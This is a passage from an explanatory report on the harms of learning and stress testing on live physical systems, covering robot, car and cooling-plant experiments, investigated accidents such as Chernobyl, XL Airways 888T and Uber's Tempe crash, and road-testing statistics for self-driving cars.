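where $p$ is the adversary's estimate of its best chance of dislodging the object, and $\alpha$ sets how much this matters. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a grasp that the adversary expected to break 80% of the time would count as 0.6. The grasping policy therefore learned to prefer firm grasps over ones that barely held.

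The robot attempted about 9,000 grasps against the shaking adversary and 2,000 against the snatching one. It picked up an object about 3,100 times, and the adversaries dislodged it about 700 times. The team tested the policies on ten unfamiliar objects, ten times each. The policy trained against both adversaries succeeded in 82% of attempts, compared with 68% for a policy trained on 56,000 grasps without an adversary. With a weaker grip, the success rates were 65% and 47%.

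The benefit was uneven. Success with a hand tool fell from ten out of ten to six out of ten, which may reflect residual harm or chance. If the two policies were equally good with the tool, all four failures would fall on the same policy about 9% of the time.

Pinto and colleagues give no figures for damage to the robot or the objects. They reduced the gripping force from 35 newtons to 7 during training to favour the adversary. This probably protected the hardware too, because a loosely held object slips out before the arms pull very hard on each other. The robot later succeeded with full gripping force, which shows that training need not use the forces the robot will meet later. A walking robot can't be protected as easily, because it falls with its full weight.

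### Learning on a real car

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. Its inputs were images from one camera, its speed and its steering angle. The reward was forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the policy that earned the most reward was the one that drove the car furthest before the driver intervened.

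This made the driver both the main safeguard and the source of the training signal.

1. The policy chose a steering angle and a target speed, and the computer added random noise so that the car would explore.
2. If the car left its lane and could not recover, the driver took control. Touching the brake, throttle or steering wheel, or pressing an emergency stop, disconnected the computer.
3. The attempt also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h.
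4. The driver returned the car to the middle of the road while the computer updated the policy.

The speed limit mattered because a car at 10 km/h covers 2.8 metres a second and carries 1/64 of the energy it would have at its top speed of 80 km/h. The noise also had to be chosen carefully. More varied noise produces more exploration, but Kendall and colleagues note that the driver can more easily anticipate small disturbances that die away quickly.

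The quickest version learned to drive the whole route in 11 attempts, covering 195.5 metres in 15 minutes. It first compressed each camera image into a short description. A version that used the raw images took 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and still needed one intervention in its test. Driving straight ahead at a constant speed led to an intervention every 22.7 metres. The team had used a simulator to choose the learning settings, which reduced trial and error on the road.

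The paper reports no collision or injury, but the two versions together drove less than half a kilometre in training. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the team stopped the attempt and restored the policy from before it, so that the car would not learn from an interruption unrelated to its driving. The car's driver was responsible for protecting other road users.

Kendall and colleagues point out that interventions become rarer as the car improves, which weakens the training signal. Drivers may also become less attentive when they no longer have to intervene every minute or so. The trial was too short to show how well a person would supervise a car that almost never needs help.

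### People who correct robot arms

Robot arms can learn in a similar way, with a person taking over through a hand controller. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) notes that each mistake by a robot hand uses up robot time and requires someone to reset the task and check the hardware. A person who steps in before a failure becomes unrecoverable saves this work. The paper's method also trains a model to predict when the person would take over, so that one intervention can discourage many similar mistakes.

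Recent studies measure the intervention rate, the share of the robot's steps under human control. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a new method reduced the average rate from 47.1% to 32.3% over five tasks on a real arm. Average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and training time fell from 80.7 minutes to 63.0. If the rates applied to the whole training time, a person controlled the robot for about 38 minutes with the older method and 20 with the new one.

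*UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer interventions than HIL-SERL, a widely used human-in-the-loop method, and a slightly higher success rate. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains the robot's policy together with the part of the system that decides when to intervene. A person can still override the robot for safety.

A lower intervention rate is useful, but it doesn't measure safety. The rate includes times when a person takes over to prevent a collision and times when they take over to show the robot a quicker way to insert a memory module. It can also fall because a person steps in too late. To measure harm, teams would need to record separately how often the arm hit something, how hard, and whether a person could have stopped it.

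### Cooling plants

Cooling plants are easier to protect than robots that must balance, because temperatures change slowly and a conventional controller can take over. Overheating can still damage servers or make a building uncomfortable for occupants who did not agree to the experiment.

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describe a system that learned to control the fans and water valves on a Google server floor. It began with almost no knowledge of how they affected temperature and air pressure. For three hours, it changed each setting at random every 30 seconds within two limits:

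$$u[t+1]=\max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u[t]+v)\big),\qquad v\sim\text{Uniform}(-\Delta,\Delta)$$

Here $u[t]$ is the current setting, $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the ends of a range that appeared safe based on past operation, and $\Delta$ is the largest change allowed in one step. If a fan could run between 40% and 80% of full speed and $\Delta$ were 5 percentage points, crossing the range would take at least eight steps, or four minutes. Limiting each change protected the equipment, since large jumps may wear it out.

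These limits restrict the settings directly but the temperature only indirectly. Many fans could drift towards low speed together while each stayed within its range. Lazic and colleagues report no overheating or damage, but they don't give a separate count of how often temperatures exceeded their targets during the three hours.

The exploration produced useful data. The researchers built one controller from these three hours and another from a week of ordinary operation, then ran each for about a day. Under comparable conditions, the controller built from exploration cost 110.2 units to run and the one built from ordinary operation cost 117.9. A third, trained on three hours in which the system always chose what currently looked best, cost 140.4. The ordinary data were less informative because the old controllers had kept conditions steady. The researchers estimated that the new method could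 save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs, though the old controllers were cheaper when the servers were less busy and the cooling water was cold.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes longer trials on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the system chose 12 settings for the plant that chills the buildings' water.

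1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed rules. The rules could restrict both the range of a setting and the size of each change, and chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the effect of each combination on 24 measurements, such as water temperatures. The system rejected a combination unless

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$$

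where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the networks, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ was 1. With a limit of 45°F, an average prediction of 44.2°F would pass if $\sigma$ were 0.5 but fail if it were 1.

3. In 95% of steps, it picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. In the other 5%, about 14 times a day, it tried something promising but uncertain.
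4. The building's own control system checked the chosen settings and could change them.
5. The conventional controller took over if the learning system broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. A person then had to flip a switch before the learning system could resume.

The learning system and the conventional controller mostly alternated day by day for three months at each site. The learning system used 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the 24 limits about as often. These results suggest that carefully limited exploration does not have to make conditions worse for a building's occupants. Luo and colleagues could not tell which precautions mattered, because weather and demand changed too much to test each precaution separately.

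Safeguards also depend on accurate sensors. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one, so the system learned to set that chiller to 47°F to reach the 45°F limit on the main thermometer. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement. If the main thermometer had been the faulty one, the same adjustment would have made the water too warm.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. The survey says the system trained offline because exploring in a live building is expensive and unsafe. That is only partly right, since the system also explored during the trials and retrained daily on the results.

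### Humanoids and falling

Humanoid robots usually learn to walk in simulation, so most of their physical falls happen in testing. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls on surfaces that included concrete and unpaved roads. The only damage was two failures, which the researchers attribute to loose screws and glue. After most falls, they had the robot walking again within five seconds. They designed it to be light and to survive impacts, and it had no arms that could break.

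Other teams train humanoids to fall with less damage. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system for the Unitree G1 that tries to predict a fall, then switches to a protective policy. The robot turns to land on its rigid torso with its head facing up when it falls sideways, and braces itself with its arms when it falls forwards. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that learned to fall in simulation before the researchers moved it to real robots.

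In the break-even inequality, a recovery policy reduces the number of falls, while a protective fall reduces $h$, the harm from each fall. But a method that protects the robot may not protect a person standing next to it. Turning to land on the torso could be the worst choice if someone is on that side.

Safety standards focus on protecting people. The current edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, dates from 2025. In the usual manual mode, it limits an arm to 250 mm per second while someone works beside it and requires that person to hold a switch that stops the arm when released. Learning by trial and error often requires faster movements, so people generally have to stay outside the guarded area while the robot explores. A separate ISO project, ISO 25785-1, covers mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, such as humanoids, which may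 collapse when their motors stop.

### How often machines break

Longer records include failures that a one- or two-hour trial would probably miss. *ROBEL* (2019) presents low-cost robots for learning research and counts broken motors at two laboratories, including those that broke during development. In *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024), researchers ran a soft robot in progressively longer training sessions. It had been active for 7.25 days when its hardware failed, 8% of the way through the longest session.

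| Machine | Time learning on hardware | Recorded events | Average time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car using raw images, Kendall and colleagues | 37 min | 35 attempts, most of which probably ended in a takeover | 1 min |
| Quadruped, Yang and colleagues | 102 min | 4 falls | 26 min |
| Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues | 20 h | 1 broken leg | 20 h |
| Soft manipulator | 174 h | 1 hardware failure | 174 h |
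| *ROBEL*, first laboratory | 9,000 h | 19 broken motors | 474 h |
| *ROBEL*, second laboratory | 5,000 h | 10 broken motors | 500 h |

The rows count events of different severity, so they don't rank safety. A takeover may involve no damage, while a broken leg stops the work. Only the two ROBEL laboratories can be compared fairly, and their rates per hour of use are almost the same. The first laboratory broke 13% of the motors it bought and the second broke 25%, but hours of use are the better denominator because a laboratory can lower its percentage by buying spares.

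The table also leaves out gradual damage, such as the wear on the Open Ant's feet, for which the hour of failure is hard to determine.

### Which safeguards have measured effects

The direct way to measure a safeguard is to run the same robot with and without it and count the damage. On hardware, this means deliberately letting robots break, so researchers usually make the comparison in simulation. The recovery policy has the best evidence of this kind. It reduced falls in four simulated tasks and performed well in a short hardware trial.

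The air hockey arm shows that starting in simulation can still leave a large gap in skill, but nobody trained a second arm from scratch to compare the damage. Soft limits on speed, force or step size are sensible, but none of these trials isolated their effect. There are good measurements of how much work human takeover requires, but not of how many accidents it prevents. Teams also often hang walking robots from a tether, but none of the trials above compared damage with and without one.

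Cheap robots would make direct experiments affordable. A laboratory could run ten robots with a safeguard and ten without, for long enough to break several motors in each group. At ROBEL's rate of about one broken motor every 480 hours, each group would break ten motors in about 4,800 robot-hours, or 20 days of continuous running per robot.

### Failures that never reach print

Even accurate records can mislead if researchers publish only their successful attempts. Suppose ten teams each run a robot for 100 hours, and such robots suffer a serious breakage every 100 hours on average. About four of the teams will have no serious breakage. If only those four publish, readers will see 400 hours without a serious breakage. The usual 95% calculation would then give an upper limit of one every 133 hours, which is lower than the true rate of one every 100 hours.

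Unpublished failures also inflate the benefits, because researchers rarely publish papers about robots that learned nothing. In the break-even inequality, the harm from training therefore looks too small and the later savings too large, and both errors favour training on live machines. Designers of new hardware have another reason to report good reliability, because durability is part of what they are trying to demonstrate.

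Researchers could reduce this bias by announcing a trial before it starts and reporting every hour of it, including the time spent adjusting safeguards. For the quadruped, that would mean including any falls that happened while the team was still choosing the thresholds.

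## Accidents during tests of live plants, aircraft and vehicles

An official body usually investigates when a test destroys a reactor or kills someone, but a robot's broken leg may never be reported in print. Three of the four cases below were officially investigated. The evidence for the fourth, about scans of industrial networks, consists of short anecdotes.

### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need electricity even if the station loses its outside supply. The designers of Chernobyl's reactors, a Soviet type called the RBMK, planned to draw this electricity from the station's own turbines, which keep spinning for a while after their steam stops. On 26 April 1986, engineers ran a stress test at Unit 4 to find out whether a turbine could power the pumps as it slowed down.

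The fullest account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their earlier findings. It includes a report by a Soviet commission. A 1982 trial at Unit 3 failed because the turbine couldn't supply suitable power for long enough, and engineers tried again with improved equipment in 1984 and 1985. Unit 4 had gone into service in 1983 without this test.

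The operators switched off or weakened several protections. On the afternoon before the test, they disconnected the emergency cooling system so it wouldn't inject water during the test. The regional grid controller then asked for a delay, and the reactor ran for about 11 hours without emergency cooling. After midnight, the operators blocked an automatic shutdown that would have triggered when both turbines stopped.

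The reserve of control rods in the core was a less visible protection. These rods absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. The operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods. At 00:28 the reactor's heat output fell unexpectedly to 30 megawatts (MW), and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up. The operators pulled out more rods to compensate but could raise the output only to 200 MW. They went ahead with the test even though the plan called for 700 MW.

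A later calculation put the reserve at eight rods. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

The accident then took less than a minute.

1. At 01:23:04 the operators cut off the turbine's steam. Four of the eight main pumps slowed with it, and the flow of cooling water fell by 10–15% over 35 seconds. The commission found no rise in power during this time.
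2. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. The rods started to move down at about 0.4 metres per second.
3. Below its absorbing part, each rod had a graphite section, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it when the rod was fully out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. As it pushed the water out of the lower core, which took about three seconds, the chain reaction there sped up.
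4. At 01:23:43 alarms signalled a rapid rise in power. The heat turned more water to steam, which also absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power rose further.
5. At 01:23:49 another alarm indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The rods jammed about halfway down, and the reactor blew apart.

Two workers died on the night of the Chernobyl accident, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The association, an industry body, also cites a United Nations committee's figure of about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Most of the people who developed these cancers were third parties.

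In 1986 Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident on an extremely improbable combination of rule-breaking by the staff, and the IAEA's advisers found this plausible. By 1992 the advisers had changed their minds on several points. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 MW. The chief engineer had approved disconnecting the emergency cooling, and this did not affect the accident. Normal procedures required the operators to block, at low power, the automatic shutdown triggered when both turbines stop. Had they left it on, it might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute earlier, because it would have inserted the same control rods.

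The IAEA's advisers now put more weight on the design. Engineers had discovered the flaw in the rods in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants that he would limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but never did. The advisers still criticized the staff for changing the test conditions on the spot instead of stopping. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer, disputed even the revised account. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the idea that a high flow of cooling water had made the reactor unstable.

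The Soviet commission also argued that an RBMK could have exploded without a test. After an automatic power cut during normal operation, the reserve of rods could have fallen below 15 within about an hour, and shutting the reactor down could then have caused an explosion. The test was still a cause, because preparing for it brought Unit 4's reserve that low, but cancelling it would have left the flaw in every RBMK.

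Soviet engineers later redesigned the control rods to remove the water beneath them and shortened full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They also added 24 fast rods that act within 2.5 seconds, and changed the fuel and absorbers so that steam would raise the power less. New rules set a minimum of 700 MW for steady operation and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

### XL Airways Germany flight 888T, 2008

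On 27 November 2008 two pilots from XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan, in southern France, to check an Airbus A320 before the airline returned it to Air New Zealand. One check covered the automatic protection against stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. The A320's computers normally limit this angle even if the pilot pulls the control stick fully back.

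According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report by the French accident investigator, the BEA, the pilot doing this check should slow the aircraft by about one knot per second, then pull the stick all the way back. If the protection works, the aircraft settles at a safe angle, but if it doesn't, the maneuver brings the aircraft close to a stall.

Airbus's procedure therefore includes other safeguards. The crew must fly at 10,000 feet or higher, in clear conditions, and avoid ice beforehand. One pilot must be a qualified test pilot, and a test engineer must brief the crew on the minimum speeds. Airbus had written this procedure for its own delivery flights and published no guidance for airlines doing such checks. Air New Zealand had adapted a list of checks from it, but neither German pilot had any training in check flights.

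The aircraft's stall protection was on. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft, probably without properly taping over the gaps around its three angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into at least two of them. The water froze at 32,000 feet, and the pilots didn't notice that two sensors had stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, which are normal angles for cruising.

The crew gave up the safety margin of testing at high altitude. An air traffic controller refused to let them perform test manoeuvres among ordinary traffic, so they shortened the programme and improvised. The captain first said that they would do the low-speed check later, on the way to Frankfurt, or skip it. He then began it at about 4,080 feet, while approaching Perpignan to land.

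The speed fell from 167 knots, and the captain pulled the stick fully back and waited for the protection, which could not act because two sensors were frozen. At 99 knots the third sensor set off a stall warning. By then the automatic trim, which adjusts the tail to hold the nose at the commanded angle, had moved to its full nose-up position. The captain applied full thrust, which pushed the nose up further, and he couldn't force it down. Conflicting speed data then made the computers switch to a simpler mode without automatic trim. The display showed an instruction to trim by hand, but the captain did not. The recordings end 62 seconds after the first warning, and all seven people on board died.

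BEA's *Information Sheet I* lists two pilots and five passengers. One passenger, an Air New Zealand captain, was recording the results in the cockpit. The other four (three Air New Zealand engineers and an official from New Zealand's aviation authority) were on board to travel on to Frankfurt. If those four had taken another flight, the accident would have killed three people instead of seven.

The investigators found that the pilots lost control while doing the check at low altitude, unaware that the sensors had frozen. They also cited poor coordination and the pilots' lack of training. The German pilots sometimes spoke German, which the New Zealand captain didn't understand. Other factors on the BEA's list, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, include the failure to protect the sensors during rinsing and the lack of rules for flights that carry no paying passengers.

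Starting at 10,000 feet would have given the pilots another 5,900 feet to recover. That might not have been enough, because they never worked out that the trim was holding the nose up.

The BEA recommended better stall training and a study of how crews learn that the flight controls have changed mode. The European regulator, EASA, also drafted rules for check flights after maintenance. Sofema Aviation Services, a training company, traces these rules to the Perpignan accident, and EASA's *Maintenance check flights (MCFs)* (2013) attributes them to safety recommendations. According to the timetable in EASA's *Opinion No 01/2017* (2017), drafting began in 2011 and would finish in early 2019, more than ten years after the crash.

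### Scans of industrial control networks

Security testers usually begin by finding out which machines are on a network. One way is a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address in a range and records which ones reply. Office computers normally handle these messages without trouble. Sandia National Laboratories (2005), a US government research centre, gives examples of them causing problems on networks that control physical equipment.

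One network sweep reached the controllers of robot arms nine feet long. An arm whose controller had been in standby swung through 180 degrees. The only person in the room was out of its reach. In a chip factory, a sweep to list the connected machines made a production system hang, which ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In a third case, a gas utility hired consultants to test its office network, and they carelessly strayed into another part of it.

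None of these accounts mentions anyone switching off a safeguard. The problem was probably that many industrial controllers are designed to handle only a few kinds of message from a few known machines, and can behave unpredictably when they receive anything else. The controller's standby mode gave little protection because the arm still had power.

These accounts are weaker evidence than the other cases because Sandia National Laboratories doesn't name the companies, and there is no official investigation to check the accounts against. The factory sweep is also a borderline case of robustness testing, because its purpose was to take an inventory. But a security test might begin with the same sweep and have the same result.

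Sandia National Laboratories warns that wrong instructions to an industrial system can damage equipment and injure or kill people. *Cyber Security Assessments of Industrial Control Systems*, a guide from Britain's CPNI, distinguishes these assessments from ordinary security tests of office networks. It advises testers to work with the plant's staff throughout, so that each group learns from the other and the staff can fix weaknesses as the testers find them. The staff are also more likely to know which controllers are fragile and how to stop a machine that moves unexpectedly.

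A sweep is often unnecessary. Network switches keep tables of the machines connected to them, and engineers can read these tables or record ordinary traffic without sending anything to a controller. If they need to send test messages, they can use a spare system or wait until the plant shuts down for maintenance. A spare system, like a simulator, may differ from the real plant in a way that matters to the test. For any test near a live robot arm, engineers need to cut the arm's power or keep people out of its reach.

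### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

Uber was testing an automated driving system, still in development, in modified Volvo cars on public roads in Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

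Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation disabled both whenever the computer was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said it could not make its system work alongside Volvo's braking at the time. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

If Uber's own system recognized a collision too late to avoid it, its design ruled out emergency braking to soften the impact. The operator was supposed to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone.

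The timeline below combines the NTSB's findings with details that Fortune (2019) and Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 s | The system changed its classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path |
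| 1.2 s | The system recognized that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 s | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer left |
| 0 s | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The classification problem came partly from the design, which made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

A rough calculation shows what the missing braking could have done. The car had approached at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, and at that speed it would cover 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. With strong braking of 7 metres per second squared, the speed $v$ after a distance $d$ is

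$$v=\sqrt{v_0^2-2ad}$$

where $v_0$ is the starting speed and $a$ the braking rate. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond, it would have been about 27 mph. Either way, the car would still have hit Herzberg, but with between a fifth and a half of the energy it had at 39 mph.

At this braking rate, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 29 metres to stop. An operator who took 1.5 seconds to react would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before impact to stop in time. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

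Investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Kendall and colleagues had foreseen a similar problem for drivers who rarely need to intervene. The investigators' other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

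After the crash, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving, which the NTSB judged had reduced the risk. Uber also changed its software and, Fortune reported, told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is encouraging, but Uber already knew which crash the software had to avoid. An NHTSA letter (2020) records a recommendation that the agency set requirements for companies testing such systems, as part of a proposal for safety self-assessments.

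### Did people remove protections to make the tests possible?

The protections in these accidents fit, to varying degrees, a pattern in which people switch off a protection because it interferes with a test, and the test then causes the harm that the protection would have prevented.

| Protection | Did someone remove it for the test? | Effect on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, emergency cooling | Yes | None, according to the IAEA's advisers |
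| Chernobyl, two-turbine shutdown | Partly, since normal low-power procedures also required this | Probably none |
| Chernobyl, reserve of control rods | No, operators used it up to raise the power | Decisive, together with the rods' design |
| Flight 888T, stall protection | No, water froze in the sensors | Decisive |
| Flight 888T, minimum height | Yes, to fit the check into a shortened flight | Left less room to recover |
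| Industrial networks | No known removal | Not applicable |
| Uber, Volvo's emergency braking | Yes, it was incompatible with Uber's system | Removed a chance to avoid or soften the crash |
| Uber, second operator | No known need in the test | Left nobody to notice that the first was distracted |

The accident involving Uber's car is the closest parallel to robustness training. Its developers couldn't run their system alongside Volvo's, so they disabled Volvo's without fully replacing it. AI laboratories face a similar choice when they test models without the usual safeguards.

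Chernobyl fits the pattern much less well than its reputation suggests. The staff disabled protections for the test, but leaving them on would probably not have saved the reactor. Flight 888T fits only because of its low altitude, and the network scans do not fit at all.

In each of these accidents, people relied on a fallback that they had not checked under the conditions of the test. Chernobyl's operators relied on the shutdown rods, the A320's captain on the stall protection and Uber on an attentive operator. This must be true to some extent of any accident, because an accident means that the last fallback failed. The observation is still useful because engineers can identify, before a test, what will prevent harm if the system under test fails, and check that safeguard separately.

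Departing from the test plan was also dangerous. Chernobyl's operators accepted less than a third of the planned power, and the A320's crew did the check at less than half the required height. Somebody could have called off either test. But Uber's car was on its second lap of an established route, so a rule to stop when the plan changes would not have saved Herzberg.

### What a handful of accidents can't show

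The cases are here because they ended badly or nearly did, so they can't show how often live tests cause harm. They also can't show how much removing a protection raises the risk, because that depends on how many harmless tests did the same. Let $a$ be the share of harmful tests in which people removed a protection, and $b$ the share among all tests. The risk with a protection removed, divided by the risk without, is

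$$\frac{a\,(1-b)}{b\,(1-a)}$$

If we count Chernobyl and Tempe as removals and the other two cases as not, $a$ is one half. If people remove a protection in 10% of all tests, the risk is nine times as high when they do. If they remove one in half of all tests, the risk is the same with or without the protection. Nobody has measured $b$ for these kinds of test, and four selected cases are far too few to estimate $a$.

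Chernobyl's test programmes of 1984 and 1985 also called for disconnecting the emergency cooling, and neither test destroyed a reactor. Estimating the risk of such tests would require records of the uneventful ones, including which protections the staff switched off and how far they departed from the plan.

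## Statistics on testing self-driving cars on public roads

Road testing is the only kind of live stress test for which regulators systematically collect crash reports. For some fleets, the number of miles driven without a crash is also public. In supervised testing, a safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. In driverless operation, no one is behind the wheel, although staff may help the car remotely. Robotaxis drive most of the driverless miles, so those miles are partly a commercial service and partly a continuing test.

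### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small probability $F$ of causing a death in every mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, call $R = 1-F$ the car's reliability. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $R^n$. If a fleet manages this, the confidence $C$ that its true rate is no higher than $F$ is

$$C = 1-R^n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

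At 95% confidence, a fleet whose true fatality rate was $F$ would have only a 5% chance of driving $n$ miles without a death. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes $R$, the probability of driving one mile without a death, equal to 0.9999999891. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3.0$ and $\ln R$ is about $-1.09\times10^{-8}$, $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln R$ is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

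For rare events, it takes about $3/F$ miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car's failure rate is at most $F$ per mile. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a self-driving car's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

The figure of 275 million is a minimum. A single death along the way raises it to about 435 million. Showing that cars are safer than people takes longer still. If $\lambda_0$ is the human death rate and $\lambda$ the cars' true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for 95% confidence is

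$$n=\lambda\left(\frac{1.645}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2$$

A road test of self-driving cars that are 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference. If the cars were 10% safer, it would need about 22 billion miles.

The test also puts people at risk. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would cause an average of three deaths in 275 million miles.

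Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objects that nobody would put a car on the road without many earlier precautions. The researcher's group instead asks how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car is ten times as safe as a human driver, and believe that if it isn't, it is twice as dangerous as one. Ten million miles without a death would raise their confidence only to 92%, and 100 million would raise it to nearly 99%. If they had started at 50%, the same distances would raise it to 55% and 89%.

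### What the crash reports count

The federal crash reports described in the first section do not include mileage and need a lot of cleaning. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the 1,692 reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had often reported the same crash several times, so the reports covered only 977 incidents. The researchers removed incidents that were not really crashes, or that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these to the police.

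Comparing raw crash counts is biased against automated cars, because until June 2025 companies had to report any physical contact, while human drivers leave over half of their crashes unreported to the police. The regulator then raised its reporting threshold closer to the police standard. Counts from before and after that change are not comparable, so a fall in the total would not show that the cars had improved.

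Crash counts can make a growing service look more dangerous even when its crash rate is falling. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's robotaxis had about three times as many crashes in Los Angeles as before, but their crash rate per mile fell.

Other errors could favour the companies. Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read were partly redacted. Regulators also depend on companies to report honestly, and Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, did not fully do so in 2023.

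### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison with human drivers, and only for its driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities does not explain the difference.

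Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo researchers published the method, with earlier data, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The two analyses find almost the same overall reduction in injury crashes, but they calculate it from very different crash rates.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
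|---|---|---|---|
| All cities, Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| All cities, Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| San Francisco, Waymo | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's analysis counts every alleged injury, which raises the rate for its own cars. It also raises the rate for human drivers by adding an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, this correction explains nearly all of the difference between Waymo's human rate and the one from Teoh and colleagues. In San Francisco, Waymo also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland.

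Both choices are defensible, but they affect the result. Combining the higher San Francisco rate for Waymo's cars with the lower rate for human drivers would shrink the reduction to 47%, though this comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts minor injuries only for its cars. The evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crash less than human drivers on city streets is strong, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

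Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. The mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation does not apply directly because Waymo's category combines deaths with serious injuries, its software has changed over the years, and the national death rate includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

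About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That is a benefit if the car would have made the journey anyway, but an empty car on its way to a passenger may be adding to traffic. Human drivers would have had about 74 injury crashes over the 50 million miles, and Waymo's cars had at least 14. The cars therefore prevented about 60 injury crashes if all of those miles replaced human driving. If all of the miles were extra traffic, the cars were involved in at least 14 injury crashes that would not otherwise have happened, although other drivers contributed to many of them. The actual effect is somewhere between these two, but nobody has published the data needed to estimate it.

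### What safety drivers add

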